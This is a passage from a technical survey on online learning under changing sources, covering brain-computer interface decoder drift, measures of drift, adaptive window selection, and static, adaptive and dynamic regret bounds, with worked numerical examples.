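If a predictor uses the last m observations, its next m predictions after an abrupt shift still depend on data from the old source. The first uses only old data, and the following m − 1 mix old and new. In the cosine example, m is 2, so the new gain caused two errors.

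The windows in the theory can be far longer. The theorem of Dogariu and colleagues sets the window length m in proportion to log(Q*T/γ)/γ. With γ = 0.01, Q* = 1 and T = 10,000 steps, this gives about 1,400 before multiplying by the unspecified constant. The filtered sums also cover the whole run, so data from the old source can keep some weight until the end.

How much weight old observations keep after a shift depends on how slowly the memory fades. In a running average where each observation's weight falls by 0.1 per cent per step, observations from before the shift still carry half of the total weight 693 steps later and 1 per cent after about 4,600. A doubled gain would distort this average for thousands of steps, whereas a learner with a two-step memory recovers from it at once. Shifts are therefore hard to handle when the source is marginally stable, because predicting such a source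 can require a long memory.

Old data also continue to affect the fitted weights after the input window is cleared. Suppose the learner estimates the cosine's coefficient by least squares, weighting every step equally. After n steps at the old frequency and k at the new one, its estimate is about n/(n + k), when the right value is 0. With n = 1,000, it takes another 1,000 steps to get halfway. Three consecutive new observations are enough to compute the coefficient exactly, as (y_{t+1} + y_{t−1})/y_t, provided y_t is not zero. The estimate therefore changes slowly because of the old data, not because there are too few new data. In practice, noise makes an estimate from three observations unreliable, so discarding all the old data also has a drawback.

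### Brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces are a well-studied case in which the observation map changes while the dynamics appear to stay the same. Electrodes implanted in the cortex record neurons, and an algorithm called a decoder translates their activity into the movement of a cursor or a robotic arm. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* attributes changes in the recorded signals to slight movements of the electrode tip against the tissue, changes in the cells' surroundings, and neurons switching between active and inactive states. The set of recorded signals can turn over within days or even hours. In the notation used here, x_t is the activity of the whole neural population, f governs how it unfolds during a movement, and h determines what the electrodes pick up.

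Gallego, Perich and colleagues (*Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, 2020) recorded six monkeys on 137 days in total, over periods from three weeks to about two years. The monkeys moved a handle from a central point to one of several targets, usually eight, while electrodes recorded about a hundred neurons at a time in brain areas that plan, carry out or sense movement. The researchers reduced each day's recordings to the 8 to 15 patterns of joint activity that explained most of the variation. They then aligned each day's patterns with those of an earlier day using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear transformations that make two sets of signals as strongly correlated as possible.

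If only the way the electrodes sampled neural activity had changed, a linear transformation should make the signals from different days match again. In one monkey's motor cortex, it nearly did. On a scale where 1 is the similarity between two blocks of trials from the same day, the similarity across days averaged 0.93 after alignment and 0.38 without it. A fixed decoder also kept working on aligned signals. In one example from the planning area, a classifier identified the intended target in 73 per cent of trials on the day it was trained. On another day, it did so in 54 per cent of trials with alignment and 23 per cent without, so alignment recovered much but not all of the lost accuracy. Guessing among the eight targets would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time.

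To check whether alignment could make any two recordings look alike, Gallego and colleagues distorted the patterns nonlinearly, and the match became significantly worse. But they concede that alignment compensates for every linear transformation, so it would also hide a linear change in the brain's own dynamics. This is the ambiguity between (A, C) and (SAS⁻¹, CS⁻¹) again, and these recordings can't resolve it. The monkeys also repeated one simple task throughout, and the decoders estimated movements or targets instead of the next observation. The study therefore supports repairing h while keeping f, but it does not test a sequence learner's regret.

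The repair can be quick. In *A brain machine interface framework for exploring proactive control of smart environments*, a decoder trained on the previous day's aligned data reached its full accuracy after two trials per target, or eight in all. Sequences of two actions needed up to six trials per target. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* also provides evidence from people. It applied the same kind of alignment to two participants who imagined reaching, over 1,106 days for one and 871 days for the other.

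Longer use has shown the limits of alignment. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, analysed 73 sessions, spread over five years, in which a man controlled a cursor. They separated shifts in each channel's average activity from changes in how the channel responds to the intended direction of movement. Updating the averages helps with the shifts, which resemble the constant c in the cosine example. In one session, it raised the decoder's R² from −0.21 to 0.23, where 1 means perfect prediction and a negative value is worse than always guessing the mean. In another session, where the directional responses had changed, the old decoder scored −0.016 even with updated averages, while a retrained one scored 0.53.

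Every method that Wilson and colleagues tried without retraining on known targets failed when it had to handle a large change in one step. Aligning each day with the day before worked better, but small errors accumulated with no way to correct them. In a 60-day simulation, the user took about twice as long per target with this method as with daily retraining on known targets, which took 1.54 seconds. Inferring the intended targets from the cursor's path and retraining on them each day took 1.50 seconds, statistically indistinguishable from retraining on known targets. The comparison suggests that using fresh evidence about the task works better than matching new signals to old ones.

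The participant's month-long trial also showed that a source doesn't always keep drifting away from its starting point. With the original decoder, corrected only for shifts in average activity, he needed 6.83 seconds per target on day 14 but 3.61 seconds on day 28. Wilson and colleagues infer that his neural activity had moved back towards its earlier pattern. A learner that had deleted the old weights would have had to relearn some of them.

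Recordings can show that something has changed even when they can't identify the cause. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* computed a measure of instability from neural data, without information about what the users intended. Two people controlled a cursor with fixed decoders, one over 142 days and the other over 28. The measure's correlation with changes in their performance was 0.93 for one person and 0.72 for the other.

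## Measuring the change and deciding how much past data to use

When a change in the source makes a learner's old weights wrong, the learner has to decide how much past data to keep using. Using more data averages out more noise, but older data may describe the current source badly. The right amount depends on how fast the source is changing, which can be measured in several ways.

### Switches, path length and functional variation

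Suppose the targets in the guessing game over six steps are

0, 0, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5.

The best guess at each step is the target itself, so we take the targets as the comparator sequence. The comparator changes twice, so the number of switches is 2. The path length P_T is the total distance it moves, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

The functional variation V_T adds up the largest change in the loss function from each step to the next. When the target moves from a to b, the loss of a guess u changes by

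(u − b)² − (u − a)² = (a − b)(2u − a − b).

This is a straight line in u, so for guesses between 0 and 1 its absolute value is largest at 0 or 1. The move from 0 to 1 changes the loss by at most 1, and the move from 1 to 0.5 changes it by at most 0.75, so V_T = 1 + 0.75 = 1.75.

A target that rises steadily from 0 to 1 gives a different picture.

| Targets | Switches | Path length | Functional variation | Largest step |
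|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.2 |

The steady rise has more switches but is lower on every other measure. Counting switches works well for abrupt shifts, but under gradual drift nearly every step is a switch, however small the change.

Path length can also mislead, because targets that change in very different ways can have about the same path length. In *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Huang and Wang (2023) compare sequences of N targets whose path lengths are all about √N, or 1,000 when N is a million. In one, the target alternates up and down by 0.001 at every step, so a learner may as well treat it as constant. In another, it jumps by 1 at each of the first 1,000 steps and then stops changing. In a third, it moves by 0.001 at every step but keeps the same direction for 100 steps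 at a time.

Huang and Wang therefore count quasi-stationary segments. A stretch of k steps, with one observation per step, is quasi-stationary if the target moves by at most about 1/√k, roughly the statistical error of an average over the stretch. The hopping sequence is a single segment, the sequence with early jumps has about 1,000, and the sequence with long runs has about 10,000.

### Discrepancy

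When observations are noisy, it makes more sense to compare expected losses. Let P and Q be the distributions of the data at two times, and let L_P(g) be the expected loss of a model g under P. The discrepancy is the largest gap in expected loss over a class G of models:

disc(P, Q) = max over g in G of |L_P(g) − L_Q(g)|.

If V_T uses expected losses, it is simply the sum of the discrepancies between successive steps.

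*New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) introduced this measure to the study of drift. Earlier work had used the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities that P and Q assign to each outcome. Mohri and Muñoz Medina object that the L1 distance ignores the loss and the models, and can be large even when learning is easy. For example, if a noiseless target moves from 0.50 to 0.51, the two distributions have no outcome in common, so their L1 distance is 2, the largest possible. The discrepancy for constant guesses with squared loss is only 0.0101.

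So far, the drift rate has limited how much f or h changes per step. In the theorems below, it limits how much the distribution of the data changes per step, and D is the largest discrepancy between successive steps.

### What the data can reveal

If there is no noise and the learner sees the whole loss function after each step, it can calculate the number of switches, the path length and the functional variation so far. Noise makes this calculation unreliable. For example, the best prediction for a fair coin is always 1/2, so the true path length is zero. But successive flips differ about half of the time, so the path length calculated from T flips is about T/2.

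No formula can fix this with only one observation per step, because the same flips could have come from a source that switches between "always 0" and "always 1" in exactly that pattern. That source would drift as much as possible, even though its data match those of a source that never drifts. For this reason, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) say in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* that estimating the drift explicitly is often impossible.

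A learner can estimate the discrepancy between two long blocks of data, because the noise averages out within each block. It can also estimate the discrepancy between two single steps if it receives many samples at each. Mohri and Muñoz Medina use a variant of discrepancy that needs only inputs, not labels. Switches are harder to count, because distinguishing a mean shift of ε from noise takes on the order of 1/ε² observations. A learner can therefore find large, rare switches but will miss small, frequent ones.

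### The best window under steady drift

Suppose the learner picks the model with the smallest loss on its n most recent samples. The learner's error is how much this model's expected loss on the current source exceeds that of the best model in the class. This error has two parts.

The statistical error arises because a poor model can fit the data well by chance. It is about √(d/n), where d measures the complexity of the class. For classifiers, d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

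The drift error arises because the samples come from older sources. A sample that is i steps old comes from a distribution at discrepancy at most iD from the current one, which averages to about nD/2 over the window. This counts twice, because drift can make the chosen model look better than it is and the best model look worse. Together, and without the constants,

error ≈ √(d/n) + nD.

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives −½√d · n^(−3/2) + D = 0, so the best window is

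n = (d/(4D²))^(1/3).

At this n, the statistical error is twice the drift error, and the total is about 1.9(dD)^(1/3). With d = 10 and D = 0.0001, the best window is about 630 samples.

| Window n | Statistical error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.326 |
| 315 | 0.178 | 0.032 | 0.210 |
| 630 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 1,260 | 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.215 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.032 |

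Even with a million stored samples, a learner can't get this sum below 0.19, because all but the latest few hundred are too old to help. Reducing the error tenfold would require drift a thousand times slower and a window a hundred times longer. The window length needn't be exact, though, since halving or doubling it raises the error by only 11 to 14 per cent.

Helmbold and Long began this line of work in 1991 by studying a target function that drifts while the input distribution stays fixed. In 1992, Bartlett let the joint distribution of inputs and labels drift, but limited the L1 distance between the distributions at successive steps. Mohri and Muñoz Medina recount that, in this setting, Long proved that learners can achieve an error of order (dD)^(1/3), and Barve and Long proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. Mohri and Muñoz Medina then obtained the same rate using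 discrepancy instead of the L1 distance, which gives a tighter bound when the drift hardly affects the losses.

### The faster rate when some model is exactly right

The rate improves if some model in the class is exactly right at every step, even though the right model may change. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, review this case. Without noise, a model that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs gives itself away after about 1/ε samples. With noise, even the best model makes mistakes, and it takes about 1/ε² samples to tell apart two models whose error rates differ by ε. The statistical error therefore drops from √(d/n) to about d/n, up to a logarithm, and the trade-off becomes

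error ≈ d/n + nD.

If D is the probability that two successive target functions disagree on a random input, the best window is now √(d/D) and the error is 2√(dD). In the numerical example, the window is about 316 samples and the error is 0.063, a third of its previous value.

Helmbold and Long proved the √(dD) rate with an extra logarithmic factor, which Long later removed. Helmbold and Long also showed that for some common classes, such as linear separators, no algorithm can beat this rate. The small-swing pendulum resembles this case because an exact two-weight rule always exists, but the theorems are about classifying independent samples.

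### Choosing the window without knowing the drift rate

The formulas for n require D, which the learner usually doesn't know. Hanneke and colleagues avoid needing D in the case where, at each step, some model is exactly right. They extend the window into the past for as long as some model makes only a few mistakes on it, roughly d times a logarithm. Without noise, only drift can cause every model to make mistakes on the window. The method fails when there is noise, because mistakes then accumulate even without drift.

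Mazzetto and Upfal solved the noisy case. Their algorithm doesn't try to measure the drift. It only checks whether a longer window would do harm:

1. Start with a window of n = 1.
2. Compute the discrepancy between the last n samples and the last 2n.
3. If it is at most four times the statistical error of n samples, double n and repeat.
4. Otherwise, stop and use the last n samples.

Doubling the window always lowers the statistical error, and it can't raise the drift error by more than the true discrepancy between the two windows. If the measured discrepancy is small, doubling is therefore safe. If it is large, some source within the last 2n steps must differ substantially from the present one, and every longer window would include it. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best achievable trade-off, apart from a very small term of order √(log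 log n / n).

The thresholds are conservative, though. Suppose the learner has seen a thousand 0s when the source changes and produces only 1s. For constant guesses with squared loss, the discrepancy between two windows is the difference between their averages. Let the statistical error be 1/√n and the threshold 4/√n, where n is the length of the shorter window. After 90 ones, every doubling of the window still passes the test, so the learner averages the last 1,024 readings and guesses 0.09. After one more reading, the last 128 readings average 0.711 and the last 256 average 0.355. The difference of 0.355 just exceeds the threshold of 0.354, so the algorithm stops at 128 and the guess rises to 0.71.

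This delay doesn't contradict the theorem, because its constants are large. The proof multiplies the statistical error by 21. If we take that error to be √(d/n) with d = 10, the product doesn't fall below 1 until n exceeds 4,410. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales but gives little information about small windows.

The guarantee improves on the (dD)^(1/3) rate when the source moves back and forth, because it depends on the largest discrepancy between the present and any step in the window, not on the sum of the changes in between. Mazzetto and Upfal construct a source whose labels flip on two small sets of inputs in turn, so that it changes by D at every step but is never more than D from its current distribution. With d = 2, D = 0.0001 and a million samples, the steady-drift formula gives an error of about 0.11. Their algorithm can use all the samples, so its error is of order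 D + √(d/T), or about 0.0015 ignoring constants and the small extra term.

The discrepancy can be hard to compute. For many classes of classifiers, computing it amounts to flipping the labels on half of the samples and finding the model with the fewest mistakes, which is computationally hard for some classes. For linear regression with squared loss, it is a quadratic problem that a known method can solve.

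Huang and Wang avoid computing the discrepancy by testing only the fitted models. Their method fits a model to each candidate window of recent data and compares it with the model fitted to each shorter candidate window, measuring both models' losses on the shorter window's samples. It rejects the longer window if its model's loss is higher by more than a threshold in any comparison. The learner then uses the longest window that remains. A change that affects only the losses of bad models doesn't cause a rejection, because the method never evaluates those models.

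Testing against every shorter window can also reveal a shift sooner. In the example with 0s and 1s, the gap in squared loss is the square of the difference between the averages, so a threshold of 16/i corresponds to the earlier 4/√n. If the candidates are powers of two and the full history, the test first rejects the full history after 24 ones, compared with 91 for the doubling method. At that point, the last 32 readings average 0.75 and the full history averages 0.02, but the doubling method never compares these two windows directly. This is only one example, and the thresholds in Huang and Wang's theorem also contain a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant.

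To save memory, their online version permanently discards data that fall outside the window, so the window can grow by at most one step at a time. This works badly if the source later returns to an earlier state, as neural activity appeared to do in Wilson and colleagues' participant.

### Dependent observations

Most of these results allow the distribution to change but assume that the samples are independent. A sequence learner's samples are dependent because each consists of several past observations and the next one, so neighbouring samples share nearly all of their data.

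Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, allow dependence that fades with time. Their condition, β-mixing, requires observations k or more steps ahead to become nearly independent of the past as k grows. They assume that the remaining dependence falls at least as fast as k^(−r) and that the total drift over T steps grows no faster than T^α, with α below 1. Their learner trains on widely spaced samples from a recent window, since these are almost independent. Its total expected loss exceeds that of the best model for each step by at most order

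T^((3 + (2 + α)r)/(3 + 3r)).

The exponent is below 1, so the average excess loss tends to zero, but it can do so very slowly. With r = 1 and total drift growing as √T, the exponent is 11/12. Halving the bound on the average then takes 4,096 times as much data, compared with 64 times when the dependence fades very fast. After a million steps, the learner trains on every 32nd observation from about the last 316, which gives it nine samples. Choosing the window and spacing requires knowing α and r. Hanneke and Yang leave open whether the rate can be improved.

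A frictionless pendulum doesn't satisfy the mixing condition at all. Its first few observations determine all later ones, so the dependence never fades.

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, drop the mixing condition. Instead of a window, they use a weight q_t for each past step. With high probability, every model g in the class satisfies

expected next loss of g ≤ Σ q_t · (loss of g at step t) + disc(q) + C√(Σ q_t²),

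where the expectation is conditional on the observed past and C depends on the complexity of the class, the largest possible loss and the required confidence. If the last n steps have equal weights and all others have weight zero, √(Σ q_t²) equals 1/√n, so the last term plays the part of √(d/n).

The term disc(q) replaces the drift error. It is the largest difference, over all models, between a model's expected next loss and the weighted average of its expected losses at earlier steps. Each expectation is conditional on the data before that step. This difference doesn't necessarily shrink as data accumulate, so the bound doesn't guarantee that learning succeeds.

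The best data for the next prediction may be old data from a similar situation, which a learner can select with weights but not with a window of recent data. Kuznetsov and Mohri consider a random walk on a ring, where the chance of stepping left or right depends on the current position. Equal weights generally give a positive discrepancy, but the discrepancy is zero if the learner puts weight only on the earlier times when the walk was at its current position.

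This discrepancy can be positive even when the source is constant. If a rule for the pendulum has a coefficient that is wrong by 0.1, its error is 0.1y_t and its squared loss is 0.01y_t². At unit amplitude, this loss is 0.01 at the top of a swing but averages 0.005 over whole swings. The gap of 0.005 arises because the pendulum's state varies while f and h stay fixed.

Kuznetsov and Mohri propose choosing the weights and the model together to minimize the weighted past loss plus the discrepancy. This requires estimating the discrepancy, which they say can be done from data under additional mild assumptions. Their bound covers the next prediction, so bounding the total loss over a run requires a further argument.

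### Signs of a wrong window

A window that is too long makes the learner lag behind the source, and one that is too short makes its predictions noisy. Suppose the target rises by 0.001 per step and each reading contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The learner predicts the next reading by averaging the last n. Those readings are on average (n + 1)/2 steps older than the one being predicted, so the prediction is too low by 0.001(n + 1)/2 on average. The noise left in the average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n.

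| Window n | Average shortfall | Remaining noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0055 | 0.158 |
| 79 | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.016 |

The window of 79 has the smallest expected squared error. A window of 10 makes successive predictions fluctuate although the target barely moves, while a window of 1,000 gives smooth predictions that stay half a unit too low. After an abrupt shift, the error of an n-step average shrinks linearly and, apart from noise, reaches zero after n steps, when the last of the old data leave the window.

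Noise in the reading can hide the lag in a single prediction error, but the average error over many steps shows it more clearly. For the pendulum, though, the average can still be close to zero, because an outdated coefficient produces errors proportional to the latest observation, so their sign changes every half swing. In that case, checking whether the errors correlate with the learner's inputs can reveal the lag.

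Such a pattern of systematic errors can come from lag or from a model class that can't represent the current source. Refitting on a shorter window helps to separate the two, because errors from lag shrink with the window, while errors from the model class remain however recent the data are.

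## Choosing the benchmark: static, adaptive or dynamic regret

When the target is 0 for the first half of a run and 1 for the second, the running-average learner misses the change almost entirely and still has static regret near zero. Switching, adaptive and dynamic regret avoid this failure by letting the comparator change, each in a different way. A small bound on one does not always imply a small bound on another.

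### Definitions

Let w_t be the learner's decision at step t, either a guess or a set of weights, and let ℓ_t(w_t) be its loss. The static regret on the interval from step r to step s is

Reg(r, s) = Σ_{t=r..s} ℓ_t(w_t) − min_u Σ_{t=r..s} ℓ_t(u).

The ordinary static regret is Reg(1, T).

For switching regret, cut the run into k segments and add up the static regret on each:

switching regret = Σ_{i=1..k} Reg(r_i, s_i).

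The comparator is then the best sequence that changes only at the cuts. The learner does not know where the cuts are, so *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires a guarantee to hold for every possible set of cuts.

Hazan and Seshadhri introduced adaptive regret in 2007 as the largest static regret on any interval:

adaptive regret = max over r ≤ s of Reg(r, s).

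*Unconstrained Online Optimization* (2020) describes it as a local version of static regret. In 2015, Daniely and colleagues refined it by fixing the length τ of the interval:

SA(τ) = max over r of Reg(r, r + τ − 1).

A learner is strongly adaptive if, for every τ, SA(τ) is at most some power of log T times the best achievable static regret over τ steps.

Dynamic regret, which Zinkevich proposed in 2003, compares the learner with a sequence u_1, ..., u_T that may change at every step:

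dynamic regret = Σ_{t=1..T} ℓ_t(w_t) − Σ_{t=1..T} ℓ_t(u_t).

If the sequence is constant, the best choice gives static regret. If it changes only at the cuts, the best choice gives switching regret.

In the two-halves run of 1,000 steps, the switching comparator switches once, and the dynamic comparator equals the target at every step.

| Learner | Static | Switching | Adaptive | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
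| Always guesses 1/2 | 0 | 250 | 125 | 250 |
| Running average | 0.6 | 250.6 | 250.4 | 250.6 |
| Repeats the last number | −248.75 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

Always guessing 1/2 has an adaptive regret of 125 because it loses 1/4 at each of the 500 steps in either half, while the best constant for that half loses nothing. The running average incurs its loss in the second half. Repeating the last number loses 1 at the switch.

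Adaptive regret depends only on the worst interval, so it need not grow with the number of changes. Suppose the target alternates between 0 and 1 every 500 steps for a million steps. A learner that always guesses 1/2 has an adaptive regret of 125, but its dynamic regret against the targets is 250,000. To bound the total loss, we have to multiply the adaptive regret by the number of segments.

### When a bound gives no information

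Static regret compares the learner with one fixed rule over the whole run, so it is of little use when every fixed rule predicts badly.

Adaptive regret shows whether the learner keeps up with the best fixed rule on every stretch of the run, but a bound on it can be uninformative for short stretches. If each loss lies between 0 and 1, the regret on τ steps can't exceed τ, however bad the learner. For a run of T steps, an adaptive bound of √T therefore gives no information about intervals shorter than √T. In a run of a million steps, it allows the learner to be completely wrong for 1,000 steps after a change. Some proven bounds are looser. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods*, give the rate of Hazan and Seshadhri's efficient method for convex losses as √(T log³ T), which is about 51,000 for a million steps, ignoring constants.

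Strongly adaptive learners do much better on short intervals. For convex losses, the best known rate is √(τ log T), which is about 118 for an interval of 1,000 steps out of a million, or 0.12 per step. The distinction between adaptive and strongly adaptive learners matters less for curved losses, because the best static regret is only logarithmic. An adaptive bound of order log² T is then enough to make a learner strongly adaptive. But log² T is about 190 for a million steps, so the bound gives no useful guarantee on the shortest intervals.

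Dynamic regret compares the learner with a rule that changes along with the source. No learner can keep it small against every sequence. On fair coin flips, a comparator that matches every flip has zero loss, while every learner has an expected loss of at least 1/4 per step. Useful bounds therefore grow with how much the comparator moves, usually measured by its path length P_T. For convex losses, the best possible rate is √(T(1 + P_T)). The coin-flip comparator has a path length of about T/2, so the rate is about 0.7T and the bound is too large to be informative.

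Orabona shows that gradient descent with its usual step size has a dynamic regret of order (1 + P_T)√T, where P_T is the path length. With T = 10,000 and P_T = 99, that is 10,000, which is trivial because regret cannot exceed T when losses are between 0 and 1. The better rate, √(T(1 + P_T)), gives 1,000 but requires a step size that suits the path length. Nobody knows this length in advance, so some methods run several step sizes in parallel.

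Path length can overstate the difficulty of a predictable change. In 2013, Hall and Willett proposed measuring only departures from a model Φ_t of how the comparator should move:

Σ ‖u_{t+1} − Φ_t(u_t)‖.

If an engineer knows how fast the pendulum's arm telescopes, a comparator that follows the known schedule adds nothing to this sum.

### Any sequence, or each step's own minimiser

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity*, distinguish two versions of dynamic regret. Universal dynamic regret allows any comparator sequence, and the bound depends on the sequence. Worst-case dynamic regret fixes the comparator u_t at each step as the minimiser of that step's loss ℓ_t.

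With a universal bound, we can choose the comparator after seeing the data, so the learner's total loss is at most

min over u_1, ..., u_T of [ Σ ℓ_t(u_t) + C√(T(1 + P_T)) ],

where C is a constant. For coin flips, we can choose the constant sequence 1/2, which has a path length of zero and loses 1/4 per step. The bound then guarantees an average loss close to 1/4, the best possible. The worst-case version allows only the flips themselves as comparators, so its bound is empty.

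Tuning a learner for worst-case dynamic regret can make its predictions worse. The best step size for gradient descent is of order √((1 + P_T)/T), which shrinks as the run gets longer if the comparator is constant, but not if the comparator equals every flip. With squared loss and a step size of 1/2, gradient descent moves its guess to the latest flip and loses 1/2 per step on average. With a step size of 0.01, which suits a constant comparator over 10,000 steps, it averages many flips and its average loss settles at about 0.2525 per step. Zhao and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting, because the minimiser of one noisy loss can be far from the minimiser of the expected loss.

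Worst-case dynamic regret can be a reasonable benchmark when there is no noise. In the two-halves run, each step's minimiser is the target, which moves only when the source changes. Worst-case dynamic regret is also the largest dynamic regret against any sequence, so a bound on it applies to every sequence. But Zhang, Lu and Yang (2020) point out in *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* that such a bound can be very loose for the other sequences.

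### From interval regret to dynamic regret

Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that a learner with low regret on every interval also has low dynamic regret if the losses change slowly. Cut the run into intervals, and let |I_i| be the length of the i-th interval and V(i) the functional variation within it. Then

dynamic regret ≤ Σ_i [ SA(|I_i|) + 2|I_i| · V(i) ].

This holds against each step's own minimiser, and for every way of cutting the run.

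The proof compares the learner with a comparator that stays fixed within each interval. Let r be the first step of an interval, u* the minimiser of ℓ_r, and u_t* the minimiser at a later step t. The learner's regret against u* on this interval is at most SA(|I_i|). The rest of the dynamic regret is the extra loss from using u* instead of u_t*. Between steps r and t, the loss of any fixed decision changes by at most V(i), so

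ℓ_t(u*) ≤ ℓ_r(u*) + V(i) ≤ ℓ_r(u_t*) + V(i) ≤ ℓ_t(u_t*) + 2V(i).

The middle inequality holds because u* minimises ℓ_r. Adding up the extra loss over |I_i| steps gives the second term of the bound.

In the two-halves run, we can cut exactly at the switch. The loss function doesn't change within either half, so both V(i) are zero and the dynamic regret is at most 2·SA(500). If the regret on every interval is at most ln 1,000, or about 7, the bound is about 14. Someone who knows only that V_T = 1 doesn't know where to cut. If they use equal intervals of length τ, the bound becomes (1,000/τ) · 7 + 2τ, which is never less than about 235. Knowing where the change happened lowers the bound from at least 235 or so to about 14, even though the learner and its predictions are the same.

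In general, short intervals make the first term large and long intervals make the second large. For convex losses, the best length gives a rate of T^(2/3) V_T^(1/3). For strongly convex losses, it gives √(T·V_T), and for exp-concave losses the proven bound also grows with the number of weights. These rates omit logarithmic factors and apply when V_T is not very close to zero. Besbes and colleagues proved in 2015 that no learner can improve on the rates for convex and strongly convex losses by more than logarithmic factors. Their method restarts gradient descent at regular intervals and requires an upper bound on V_T in advance. A strongly adaptive learner needs no such bound, because the interval length is chosen only in the proof.

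With noisy observations, though, the bound can be empty even if the source is constant, since coin flips give a V_T of about T/2.

Zhang, Lu and Yang tried the same argument with path length in place of functional variation. For convex losses, this gives a rate of T^(2/3) P_T^(1/3), again omitting logarithms. That rate is worse than √(T(1 + P_T)). With T = 1,000,000 and P_T = 1, the first is 10,000 and the second is about 1,400.

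### A random comparator that is right on average

Wang and colleagues found a better way to replace a comparator that moves often with one that moves rarely. They first show why the obvious method falls short. That method keeps the replacement fixed until the original comparator is more than a chosen tolerance ε away, then moves it to the original's current position. The replacement switches at most P_T/ε times and is never more than ε from the original.

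For strongly convex losses, a good switching-regret algorithm pays about log² T per segment. The replacement itself can lose an amount proportional to ε more than the original at every step. Without constants and logarithms, the total is

P_T/ε + Tε.

The best choice of ε is √(P_T/T), which gives a bound of order √(T·P_T). The best possible rate is T^(1/3) P_T^(2/3), which is smaller whenever P_T is less than T.

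The term Tε arises because the comparator may be any sequence and need not minimise the loss. Suppose the comparator in the guessing game is always 0.3 below the target and the replacement lags it by e. The squared loss is then

(0.3 + e)² = 0.09 + 0.6e + e².

If e is 0.05, the linear term adds 0.03 and the quadratic term only 0.0025. If the error were equally likely to be positive or negative, the linear term would average to zero.

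Wang and colleagues achieve this by moving the replacement at random. Call its position z_t and start it at z_1 = u_1. If the original comparator moves by a distance Δ smaller than ε, then

- with probability Δ/ε, set z_t to the point that lies ε away from u_{t−1} in the direction of the move
- otherwise, leave z_t where it was.

If the original moves by ε or more in one step, set z_t = u_t.

For example, let the comparator rise by 0.001 per step and let ε be 0.1. At each step, the replacement has a 1 per cent chance of jumping to a point 0.1 above the comparator's previous position. After a jump, the replacement is too high. The comparator catches up in about 100 steps and then passes it, so the replacement is too low until the next jump. Its average position still rises by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per step, the same as the comparator.

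In general, the average of z_t equals u_t at every step, its variance is at most ε², and the expected number of switches is at most P_T/ε. The linear error vanishes on average and the quadratic error is of order ε², so the total becomes

P_T/ε + Tε².

Setting ε = (P_T/T)^(1/3) gives the best possible rate, T^(1/3) P_T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

The random replacement matches the comparator's path on average at every step, so the order of the losses doesn't matter. The order would matter with a fixed staircase centred on the path. Its errors could also average to zero over time, but the losses could be steep exactly when the staircase is on the wrong side of the path.

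The random sequence is used only in the proof. The learner runs an existing switching-regret algorithm on surrogate losses, which are linear or quadratic functions built from the slopes of the real losses. The surrogates provide the smooth curvature the argument requires. Since z_t can lie outside the decision set, the algorithm works on a larger set and moves each decision back to the nearest permitted one. For merely convex losses, the surrogates are linear, so there is no quadratic error and ε can be as large as the radius of the decision set. This gives the optimal bound of √(T(1 + P_T)).

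For strongly convex losses, earlier bounds also grew with the number of weights d, at best as d^(2/3). The new bound removes this factor. For exp-concave losses, the new bound reduces the factor from d to d^(2/3). Wang and colleagues write that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, helped them find a way to construct the random sequence.

### A changing comparator as one fixed point

For linear losses, dynamic regret is a special case of static regret in a larger space. *An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Jacobsen and Orabona, 2024) proves this by stacking the decisions for all T steps into one long vector. In a run of three steps with a single number to choose at each, the comparator sequence 0, 1, 1 becomes the fixed point (0, 1, 1). The second loss, g_2·w, gets the slope (0, g_2, 0), so it depends only on the second entry. The total losses stay the same,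 so the regret does too.

The difficulty moves into the choice of how to measure the long vectors. A typical static guarantee is of order

(size of the comparator) × √(sum of the squared sizes of the slopes).

The comparator and the slopes are measured in paired norms, so a norm that makes the comparator smaller tends to make the slopes larger. In the Euclidean norm, the constant comparator 1, 1, ..., 1 has size √T. If every slope is 1 or −1, the slopes also have size √T, and the product of the two gives a useless bound of T. A good norm must make slowly changing comparators small without making the slopes large.

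Jacobsen and Orabona prove a family of lower bounds that makes this trade-off unavoidable. One consequence is that no learner can achieve a regret of order √(T × squared path length) against arbitrary sequences, where the squared path length is Σ ‖u_{t+1} − u_t‖². This measure is attractive because small steps add little to it. A comparator that moves from 0 to 1 in T equal steps has a path length of 1 but a squared path length of only 1/T. However, a norm that measures squared path length increases the slopes' total from T to about T²/2, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

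A simple example shows why. The slopes are random, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, so every learner has an expected loss of zero. The comparator rises steadily from 0 to 1 in the first half of the run and falls back to 0 in the second, or does the same with the opposite sign, whichever is better in hindsight. Over 10,000 steps, every learner's expected regret against this comparator is about 46, and it grows as √T. The comparator's squared path length is 4/T, so the hoped-for bound would be of order 2 for every T.

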